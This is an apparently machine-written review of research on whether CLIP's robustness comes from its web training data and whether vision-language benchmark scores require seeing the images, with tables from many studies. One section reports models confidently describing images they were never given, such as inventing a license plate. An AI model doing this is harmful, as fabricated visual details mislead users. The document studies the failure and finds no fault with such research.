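To isolate the effect of text, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained one model on the images with their text and another on the same images with class labels. On most of the natural shifts, both kinds of model fell on roughly the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to accuracy under shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

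They also did the reverse, keeping diverse images but removing nearly all the language. They first trained a network to match altered copies of the same picture, using 15 million Flickr images from the YFCC collection without their captions. They then gave ImageNet labels to the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one class name, and trained the network to predict those labels. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all 15 million images with their captions got 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, both above the line for ImageNet models.

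Prompts and the contrastive loss didn't explain the gain in effective robustness either. In more than a hundred tests, some prompt wordings raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing random guesses into the predictions had the same effect. Three contrastive methods trained on ImageNet's images showed little or no effective robustness.

The remaining explanation is the kind of images in the training data. Fang and colleagues attribute the gain to the images' greater diversity, but the experiments don't establish this, since YFCC differs from ImageNet in many other ways. The models in these experiments were also much less accurate than OpenAI's. Still, captions seem to have helped only indirectly, by making it possible to train on varied images that nobody had labeled.

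### An in-distribution test set for each source

If CLIP's robustness comes from its training data, predicting its accuracy under distribution shift from its ImageNet accuracy alone may be unfair. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the in-distribution test set, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when that test set came from YFCC. Each group looked more robust when the in-distribution test set came from the other group's data because that made its in-distribution score too low.

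They therefore predict shifted accuracy from two in-distribution test sets, one for each training source. If a model scores *x* on the first and *y* on the second, the baseline β(*x*, *y*) is given by

logit β(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁ · logit(*x*) + *w*₂ · logit(*y*) + *b*,

which is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is still the difference between actual and predicted accuracy:

ρ(*f*) = acc_shifted(*f*) − β(acc_A(*f*), acc_B(*f*)).

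Suppose a web-trained model gets 60% on ImageNet, 75% on a test set of web images and 55% on a shifted test set. If ordinary ImageNet models follow the line logit(shifted) = logit(ImageNet) − 0.6, the prediction from ImageNet alone is 45.2%, which gives the model an effective robustness of +9.8 points. If the fitted plane has *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.5 and *b* = −0.6, the prediction is 53.8% and the effective robustness is only +1.2 points.

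To fit real planes, Shi and colleagues trained models on ImageNet, on a web source, and on mixtures of the two. The web source was either YFCC or LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. They made the web test sets automatically by searching captions for ImageNet class names. The table gives average effective robustness, in points, on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes.

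| Comparison | Models | Predicted from ImageNet only | Predicted from both test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | +0.07 |

The ImageNet models have negative scores in the third column because Shi and colleagues fitted each baseline to all the models together, whereas Taori and colleagues had fitted theirs only to ImageNet models. The LAION models therefore led the ImageNet models by 11 points when the baseline used one test set and by almost nothing when it used two.

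Adding a second predictor always improves the fit to the models used for fitting, so models left out of the fit are a better check. For models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, that were trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3 with the second predictor. They were still 7.5 points above the prediction on ImageNet-R.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no real advantage in effective robustness. But the web test set presumably contains drawings and paintings, since LAION does. A model that can recognize drawings scores higher on that test set, which raises its predicted accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch. The method therefore, by design, gives no credit for broad coverage, even though the model is better at recognizing sketches.

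The method also requires a test set that matches each model's training data, so it can't be applied directly to models trained on private data, including OpenAI's CLIP. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the shifted test sets may not differ much from the training data of models trained on the web.

### Removing near-copies

If the web data contain the test images, or very similar pictures, CLIP's scores could partly reflect memorization. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch's images had near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model correctly classified 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates in LAION, but only 35% of those with no similar picture there.

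To find out how much this mattered, they removed the most similar images and trained CLIP again. For each test image *t*, they found its closest match in ImageNet's training set,

*m*(*t*) = max over *x* in ImageNet of sim(*t*, *x*),

where sim is the similarity of two images according to a CLIP model's features. They then deleted every web image *x* with sim(*t*, *x*) > *m*(*t*). No remaining web image was closer to a test image than ImageNet's own closest match.

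Removing near-copies of ImageNet-Sketch images from CLIP's training data meant deleting 8.3 million of about 201 million images. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still far above the roughly 14% expected of a model with the same ImageNet accuracy, based on the linear trend for models trained on ImageNet. A similar deletion lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 72.9% to 69.5%. Near-copies therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

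This procedure removes a dog sketch that resembles a test sketch, but leaves most sketches of cats, cars and chairs. A model could learn from those how drawings relate to real objects, and combine that with what it learned about dogs from photographs. The 2023 study left open whether CLIP was doing this, because removing every sketch would have required a way to recognize sketches.

### Removing a whole style

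In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) labeled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and graphics) or ambiguous. They used these labels to train and check classifiers that sorted the rest. At least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 pruning were renditions, or about 12 million.

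They then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on 57 million images with a different mixture of styles. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images in the wrong style. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
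| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Replacing less than a quarter of the photographs with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on photographs by less than a percentage point. The model trained only on photographs generalized to renditions a little. Its 17.8% accuracy on them may be slightly inflated, because the filter was about 98% precise and could have let through around a million images that weren't photographs.

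Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that this directly challenges their 2023 conclusion, but the two results are compatible. Most of CLIP's success with sketches depends on having sketches in its training data, but those sketches needn't resemble the test images.

On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist almost entirely of photographs, the models trained without renditions had the same effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION data. The 2023 pruning of near-copies also left accuracy on ObjectNet nearly unchanged. Neither renditions nor near-copies can therefore account for CLIP's advantage on photographs, although most of that advantage disappears with Shi and colleagues' second in-distribution test set.

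These models were small compared with the original CLIP. Removing renditions caused about the same relative loss with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the loss to persist at larger sizes, but they couldn't test this.

### Correlations in CLIP's own data

ImageNet-A contains photographs that an ImageNet model got wrong, and a model trained on other data may make different mistakes. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore built a test, CounterAnimal, around CLIP's mistakes. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, and labeled the backgrounds by hand. They looked for animals that a CLIP model trained on LAION recognized much better on one background than on another. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow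 but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

The finished test has photographs of 45 kinds of animal, 7,174 on backgrounds that are easy for that model and 5,926 on hard ones. Every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested lost 9 to 30 points of accuracy on the hard backgrounds. They conclude that ImageNet models, which lost only 8 to 20 points, are more robust to these correlations.

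Raw drops tend to favor accurate models, so comparing models that do about equally well on the easy backgrounds is fairer. The table pairs some of their results this way. A ViT (vision transformer) is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

| Model | Training data | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 52.2% |
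| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 56.6% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion pairs | 82.2% | 66.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 85.4% | 70.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion pairs | 89.3% | 79.9% |

The ImageNet models' lead shrinks to between zero and five points, and in one comparison OpenAI's CLIP is slightly ahead. Part of the remaining lead may come from how Wang and colleagues built the test. They chose the backgrounds because a CLIP model did badly on them, which puts similar models at a disadvantage, just as the filtering of ImageNet-A penalized networks like ResNet-50. CounterAnimal is therefore weak evidence that ImageNet models are generally more robust, but better evidence that CLIP has shortcuts of its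 own, because models trained on other web data also did worse on the backgrounds chosen with the LAION model. CLIP's large advantage on the older tests doesn't extend to these photographs.

More data from the same source barely helped. With the ViT-B/16 network, going from 400 million LAION pairs to 2 billion reduced the drop only from 20.9 points to 20.0. Training on 2 billion pairs that were filtered more strictly reduced it to 14.4. Larger networks also did better. Wang and colleagues report that these patterns also hold for effective robustness.

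They also tested whether captions could teach CLIP to ignore a background. They made a dataset in which the background color matched the class 80% of the time, and continued training CLIP on it with captions that named either the object alone or both the object and the color. Neither type of caption made CLIP noticeably more robust than ordinary training with class labels did, which agrees with Fang and colleagues' finding about language.

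### Distortions that are rare on the web

Synthetic tests have the same problem as the sketches. When Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C, blur and heavy compression were new to a model trained on clean ImageNet photographs, but the web is full of blurred and compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found examples of ImageNet-C's distortion types in LAION by searching for the names of the distortions. A web-trained model may do well on ImageNet-C just because its training data included similar distortions.

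LAION-C uses six distortions that are unlikely to occur even in a huge web collection:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with another picture of a similar average color.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colors.
- Vertical lines redraws the image with short colored strokes.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches from other photographs.
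- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

Each distortion has five levels, from almost harmless to so severe that either people or a standard vision transformer can only guess. The task is simpler than ImageNet's, with 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair, so that people can take the test too. Nineteen students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a class. The table gives accuracy averaged over all five levels. Guessing would score about 6%. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest overall score. GPT-4o was OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024.

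| Distortion | ResNet-50 | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Average person | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 28.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| Glitched | 20.8% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Vertical lines | 18.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 43.6% | 55.3% |
| Geometric shapes | 21.2% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 34.3% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 7.0% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 29.1% | 35.7% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 23.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 53.1% | 63.4% |
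| All six | 19.9% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 47.0% | 55.2% |

The gain from ResNet-50 to EVA-G is large, and training on these exact distortions is unlikely to explain it. Li, Klein and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people at handling unfamiliar distortions.

However, at the most severe level the stickers cover about 92% of the object, so models that still give the right answer are probably using what remains of the background, as the LAION-C study acknowledges. A robustness test can therefore reward the use of context that CounterAnimal penalizes. The LAION-C study also found that models and people often failed on different images.

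The evidence that the distortions are new is reasonable but indirect. LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 compared with 40 on a standard measure of distance between image collections. Models also do worse on LAION-C, but that is weaker evidence, because covering an object makes it harder to recognize even when the covering is familiar. The distorted images do retain some useful information, since training one web-trained model on them raised its accuracy from 45% to 81% on mosaics and from 25% to 67% on stickers.

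Some models also rank differently on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.66 (Kendall's tau), which implies that about one in six pairs of models switched order.

Web data did not guarantee a good result either. Two vision transformers had almost the same ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, 85.5% and 85.4%. The one pretrained on the full ImageNet database scored 47.1% on LAION-C, and the one pretrained as a CLIP model on LAION scored 36.4%. The two models split images into patches of different sizes, which may explain some of the difference.

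### How papers report robustness in 2026

Despite these findings, recent papers still evaluate web-trained models on the older test sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) treats ImageNet as CLIP's in-distribution test set, and ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R as natural shifts. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts ImageNetV2 as in-distribution rather than as a shift. The out-of-distribution benchmarks it calls standard are ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and a synthetic set that varies an object's size, position and rotation.

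*CLIMP* (2026) introduces a model trained like CLIP but with a different network design. Its main robustness result is the model's unweighted average accuracy on five variants of ImageNet, 35.2%, which is two points higher than that of the best vision transformer in the comparison. This average doesn't separate robustness from general accuracy. CLIMP's lead was about three points on ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet, so at least some of the improvement may be general accuracy. *CLIMP* also argues that network design can matter more for robustness than the amount of data, but bases this on only one of the five test sets, ImageNet-O, which contains images of objects outside ImageNet's classes.

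### Is wide coverage a kind of robustness?

One view is that wide coverage is real progress, however a model achieves it. Someone who needs to sort drawings benefits from a model that recognizes drawings, whether or not its training data included any. People also learn to read maps and cartoons by seeing them. Adding 13 million renditions to the training data raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points, twice the gain on ImageNet-R from the best augmentation in Hendrycks and colleagues' study, though the tests and models differ.

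The opposing view is that web data improves test scores only by adding the kinds of images used in the tests to the training set. On this view, a CLIP model's score on ImageNet-Sketch measures how well it learned sketches and can't predict how it will perform on a kind of image it hasn't seen. Mayilvahanan and colleagues take this position in their 2024 paper and regard generalization to new styles as unsolved.

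Both views fit the results on sketches, so the disagreement is mostly about what a robustness score should predict. If future images will come from the same broad mixture as the web, a model deserves full credit for its coverage. If they will come from a new instrument or a rare setting, a high score on sketches is little help in choosing a model. The second view is also incomplete, because CLIP kept its advantage on unusual photographs after both near-copies and renditions were removed.

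Researchers could reasonably credit a web-trained model with its accuracy on sketches, but call it robust only if it is accurate on kinds of images missing from its training data. For models trained on LAION, they can search the data and retrain without a given style, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did. OpenAI has not released the 400 million image-text pairs used to train the original CLIP, so nobody outside the company can do the same for that model.

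## Do scores of vision-language models show that they see?

CLIP can only match pictures to phrases. Newer vision-language models connect an image encoder to a large language model, so people can ask them almost anything about a picture, and benchmarks can test much more than naming objects. But a language model may be able to answer the questions from their text alone. The image-removed test measures how often this happens by giving a model a benchmark's questions without the images.

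### How the text gives answers away

MMMU is a benchmark of 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, each with at least one image and usually four possible answers. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that language models that can't process images got some of the questions right. One question asks for the five stages of a viral infection of a bacterium, as labeled in a figure. Only one option lists the stages in the order they happen, so anyone who knows the biology can pick it without the figure.

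Yue and colleagues built MMMU-Pro to remove questions that models can answer without seeing the image. They gave every MMMU question to four text-only models ten times each, and dropped it if at least three of the models each answered correctly more than five times. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions. Experts, with help from AI models, then increased the number of options from four to ten and discarded another 70 questions. GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU, 64.7% on the filtered questions with four options, and 54.0% with ten.

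About half of that last drop comes from fewer lucky guesses. Suppose GPT-4o knows some of the answers and guesses the rest. Guessing gets 24.9% right with the original options, so a score of 64.7% means it knows about 53%. With the longer lists, guessing gets 12.8% right, so the expected score is 59%. The other 5 points of the drop may come from wrong options that are harder to rule out.

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two kinds of shortcut that let a model answer without the image. A knowledge shortcut relies on facts the model learned elsewhere. For example, a model can estimate a refrigerator's height without watching the video because most refrigerators are about equally tall. A statistical shortcut relies on patterns in the benchmark's questions and answers. In VSI-Bench, which tests spatial reasoning about rooms,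 the answer to over half of the counting questions is "2". In the CV-Bench questions that ask which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them, and a bookcase is the correct answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

Knowledge shortcuts can make progress in language look like progress in vision. Brown and colleagues compared versions of one vision-language model built on language models of three sizes. On MMMU, enlarging the language model raised the score more than giving it the images did. On VSI-Bench, scores without the video stayed flat as the language model grew, and the gains came from vision.

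### Accuracy without the images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, ran image-removed tests at Stanford on four leading models of late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They used six benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, two video benchmarks and three with medical or microscope images. They didn't tell the models that the images were missing. For each model and benchmark they computed

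mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. The average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

A "mirage" is a model's description of an image it was never given. In a separate test of 200 questions with no image attached, the models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a Texas license plate number.

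ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 of the benchmark's training questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

This is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require reading X-rays. It is weaker evidence about the models and doctors that scored lower than the text-only model. GPT-4o wrote the questions from radiologists' reports (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *ReXVQA*), so any patterns in how it words right and wrong options probably recur in the training and test questions. The text-only model could learn those patterns from 100,000 examples. The published human scores come from three radiology residents, who are doctors still in training.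 They answered 200 questions and scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%.

The wording of a test with the images removed also affects its result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. They suggest that a model answering as if an image were there uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. If so, tests that tell the model the image is missing underestimate how much of a benchmark it can answer from text. But the model may have reasoned differently because it was told to guess, and they acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism.

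### Subtracting chance

The mirage score counts lucky guesses as accuracy that the model kept. Suppose a model scores 80% with images and 60% without on questions with four options. Its mirage score is 60/80, or 0.75. Guessing would have scored 25%, and subtracting this from both numbers gives

(60 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 0.64.

The correction is larger for questions with fewer options. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scores 75% with the scans and 50% without them, by guessing at random, has a mirage score of 0.67, although it gets nothing useful from the text.

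Asadi and colleagues report how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks, so some real scores can be corrected. The table uses a chance level of 24.9% for MMMU-Pro, which they ran with four options per question, and 20% for the other two benchmarks, which have five.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
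|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
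| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

The corrected scores are still well above zero, so the text does reveal a lot about the answers. But they are much lower than the headline figure of 70–80%, especially for Gemini 3 Pro. Asadi and colleagues also write that accuracy without images always exceeded the further gain from adding them, but these counts contradict that for Gemini 3 Pro on the medical and microscopy questions.

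In the table, accuracy with images rose by 5 to 13 points on each benchmark from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, while accuracy without images fell by 5 to 13 points, so better guessing from the text doesn't explain the leaderboard gains. But the newer model may have declined to answer more often when the image was missing, in which case its scores without images would underestimate how well it can guess.

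On some benchmarks, models can rarely answer correctly without the images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered only about 1–9% of the benchmark's questions correctly this way.

### B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for repairing an existing benchmark. Researchers choose the models they want to compare and run each one without images. They remove every question that any model got right, then give the models the images and compare them on the remaining questions. They can also train a text-only model on the removed questions, along with any training set, and remove whatever else it can answer.

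| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark, but many of them may have been fine. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, of the questions. B-Clean would then discard more than half of a benchmark even if its text gave no clue to the answers.

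The remaining questions are also an unusual selection, because all three models got them wrong without the image. If a question's text leads a model to a particular wrong answer, the model may give that answer with the image too. This could be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, which is worse than guessing. Filtering ImageNet-A caused the same problem. Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores are only useful for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

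Even those comparisons are uncertain. Cleaning changed the order of the models on two of the three benchmarks, but both times it only swapped GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in second and third place. On the cleaned MMMU-Pro, which has 428 questions, the two are 1.1 points apart, and each score has a typical error of about 2.3 points. Gemini 3 Pro came first on every benchmark before and after cleaning.

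### Training on the test set

Removing the images from a test shows which questions today's models can already answer from the text. It can miss statistical shortcuts that a model would learn from more questions of the same kind. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that designers train a text-only model on their test set before releasing the test set.

One method splits the test questions at random into five parts, trains a language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and answers in four of them, without images, and then has it answer the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every question a score from a model that wasn't trained on it. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the probability the model gives to the right option. For numerical ones, it measures how close the answer is. A high score means that models can probably answer the question without the image. Comparing the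 result with the same model's score before training separates what the model could already answer from what it learned from the test set.

| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 |

Training helped most on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which use questions generated from templates. It made almost no difference on MMMU, although GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without images. The shortcuts in MMMU therefore seem to depend mostly on knowledge the model already has, and this method isn't designed to find those. Before training, the model scored about the same on MMStar, whose makers chose questions that need the image, as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (24.2 and 25.5). Training then added 5.4 points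 on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, revealing a difference that the scores before training didn't show.

Models can pick up these patterns without seeing the test set. Brown and colleagues trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. A leaderboard would show only the 20.4-point gain, which looks like a large improvement in spatial understanding.

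Researchers repaired VSI-Bench with filters written by hand for each type of question. One filter removes questions about an object's size if the object is close to the average for its category. The filters removed 54% of the questions. The trained model's score without video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap widened from 12.4 points to 16.7. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the filters picked out questions that depend less on vision. An automatic version of the filters widened the gap less, to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

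Repairing the benchmark also changed its mix of questions. Among questions about relative direction, the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty ones but only 2% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues therefore released the repaired version as a separate test.

### Using an image that isn't necessary

A high score with the images removed shows that a benchmark doesn't require sight, but not that the model ignores images when it has them. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model relied on the image, so researchers have to infer it by comparing answers with and without the image.

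Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why training might produce models that ignore images. Let *Q* be the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer. Standard training penalizes a model for giving the right answer a low probability. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average penalty than the best possible model that uses it, and the difference is

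*H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the answer. If a question leaves four equally likely answers and the image settles which is right, the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39. If the text already makes one of two answers 90% likely, it is only about 0.33. Training then gives the model much less reason to learn to look.

This argument is about incentives, and the incentive to use the image varies widely. Across ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues tested, from scans to documents, adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points. They also trained models to decline when the image was blank or didn't fit the question. On MMStar, this cut the rate at which a model answered as if it had the right image from 38.0% to 5.2%, while its accuracy with the correct images changed by less than a percentage point. Answering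 without an image is therefore partly a habit that training can remove, and it doesn't reliably show how well a model uses the images it gets. However, after this training, one of the models wrongly declined to answer on 3.5% to 25% of valid images, depending on the training run.

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested more directly whether models use images by hiding or changing parts of them. Their main benchmark was POPE, a set of questions about whether a particular object is in the picture. They blacked out three quarters of the picture, masked only that object, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The last two columns of the table cover questions whose correct answer for the original picture was yes.

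| Model | Accuracy, full image | Accuracy, no image | Accuracy, 75% blacked out | Answers "yes", object masked | Answers "yes", object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 50% | 81% | 90% | 35% |
| InternVL3-8B | 98% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 57% | 80% | 83% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95% | 50% | 77% | 75% | 27% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 50% | 76% | 87% | 63% |

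Without the image, most of these models do no better than chance, so they clearly use it, but they need surprisingly little of it. Lan and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on the general scene than on the object itself, much as image classifiers rely on backgrounds.

The masking result is weak evidence for this, because the mask leaves a black silhouette, and a person might also say yes to a glove-shaped hole at the end of an arm. Covering the whole rectangle around the object lowered the share of yes answers further, to 74% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 44% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Replacing the object is a better test because the right answer is then no, and the models still said yes 27% to 63% of the time. Imperfect edits may explain some of those answers, and Lan and colleagues give no human scores. They tested seven open models, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial ones.

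Without images, models fell to near chance on two of the three main benchmarks used by Lan and colleagues, both of which have yes/no questions. On the third, A-OKVQA, the models scored 38% to 51%, above the 25% expected from guessing among its four options. Lan and colleagues nevertheless report that models fell to near chance on all three.

### Pictures that break expectations

If a picture contradicts what people would expect, a model that relies on expectations gets the answer wrong. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for such pictures among 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly on existing benchmarks. They kept 124 in which a misleading association, such as between an umbrella and rain in a sunny scene, seemed to cause the mistake. They checked each case by generating pictures with and without the misleading feature, and included it only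 if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points.

On the 124 original pictures, 15 models scored between 15% and 38%, while guessing would get 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same benchmarks, they scored 64% to 85%. Selection explains part of the gap, since the pictures were ones GPT-4o had got wrong, and GPT-4o tied for the lowest score. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test, and the best model on those, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 51.5%. Yang and colleagues don't report a human score.

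Yang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the generated pictures. Its accuracy on original pictures with other misleading features rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They suggest that the model learned to attend to the whole scene. It may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer, which is always wrong in these pictures. If every question has either two or four options, a chance level of 40.7% implies that about 63% have two. A model that always rejected the tempting option and guessed among the others would then score about 75%. This strategy would also lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

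*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced ContraSense, a set of 4,698 questions about generated pictures of things like black bananas and burning ice cubes. People scored 96.0%. GPT-4.1, the best of the eight models tested, scored 60.0%, and the other seven scored between 36% and 54%. On similar pictures of ordinary scenes, GPT-4.1 scored 86.1%.

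ContraSense's main score is stricter than ordinary accuracy. By the published formula, a model's score for a picture is its lowest score on six questions about that picture, so one wrong answer loses the credit for five right answers. If mistakes were independent, a model that got 92% of the questions right would score about 60%. The ordinary pictures are also an easy comparison. When Lin and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the models still averaged more than 95% on the commonsense questions. Part of the drop from 86% to 60% therefore reflects how little the ordinary questions depend on the picture.

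All eight models in the ContraSense study date from 2025 or earlier, as do the 15 that Yang and colleagues tested. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) included newer ones, such as Anthropic's Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. It used 554 pairs of pictures that differ in the number of some part, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. People counted the part correctly in 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of their wrong answers on altered pictures were the usual number.

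Newer models still had the problem, and scores on normal pictures did not reliably predict which model counts best. Sonnet 5 scored highest on normal pictures (96.9%) but got only 47.5% on the altered ones, behind the open models Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). But Alzahrani and colleagues ran these comparisons with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the scores may understate what the models can do. Turning it on for four open models raised their accuracy on altered pictures by only 3.8 points on average. Warning models that some pictures were altered added 4.3 points across all 16 models.

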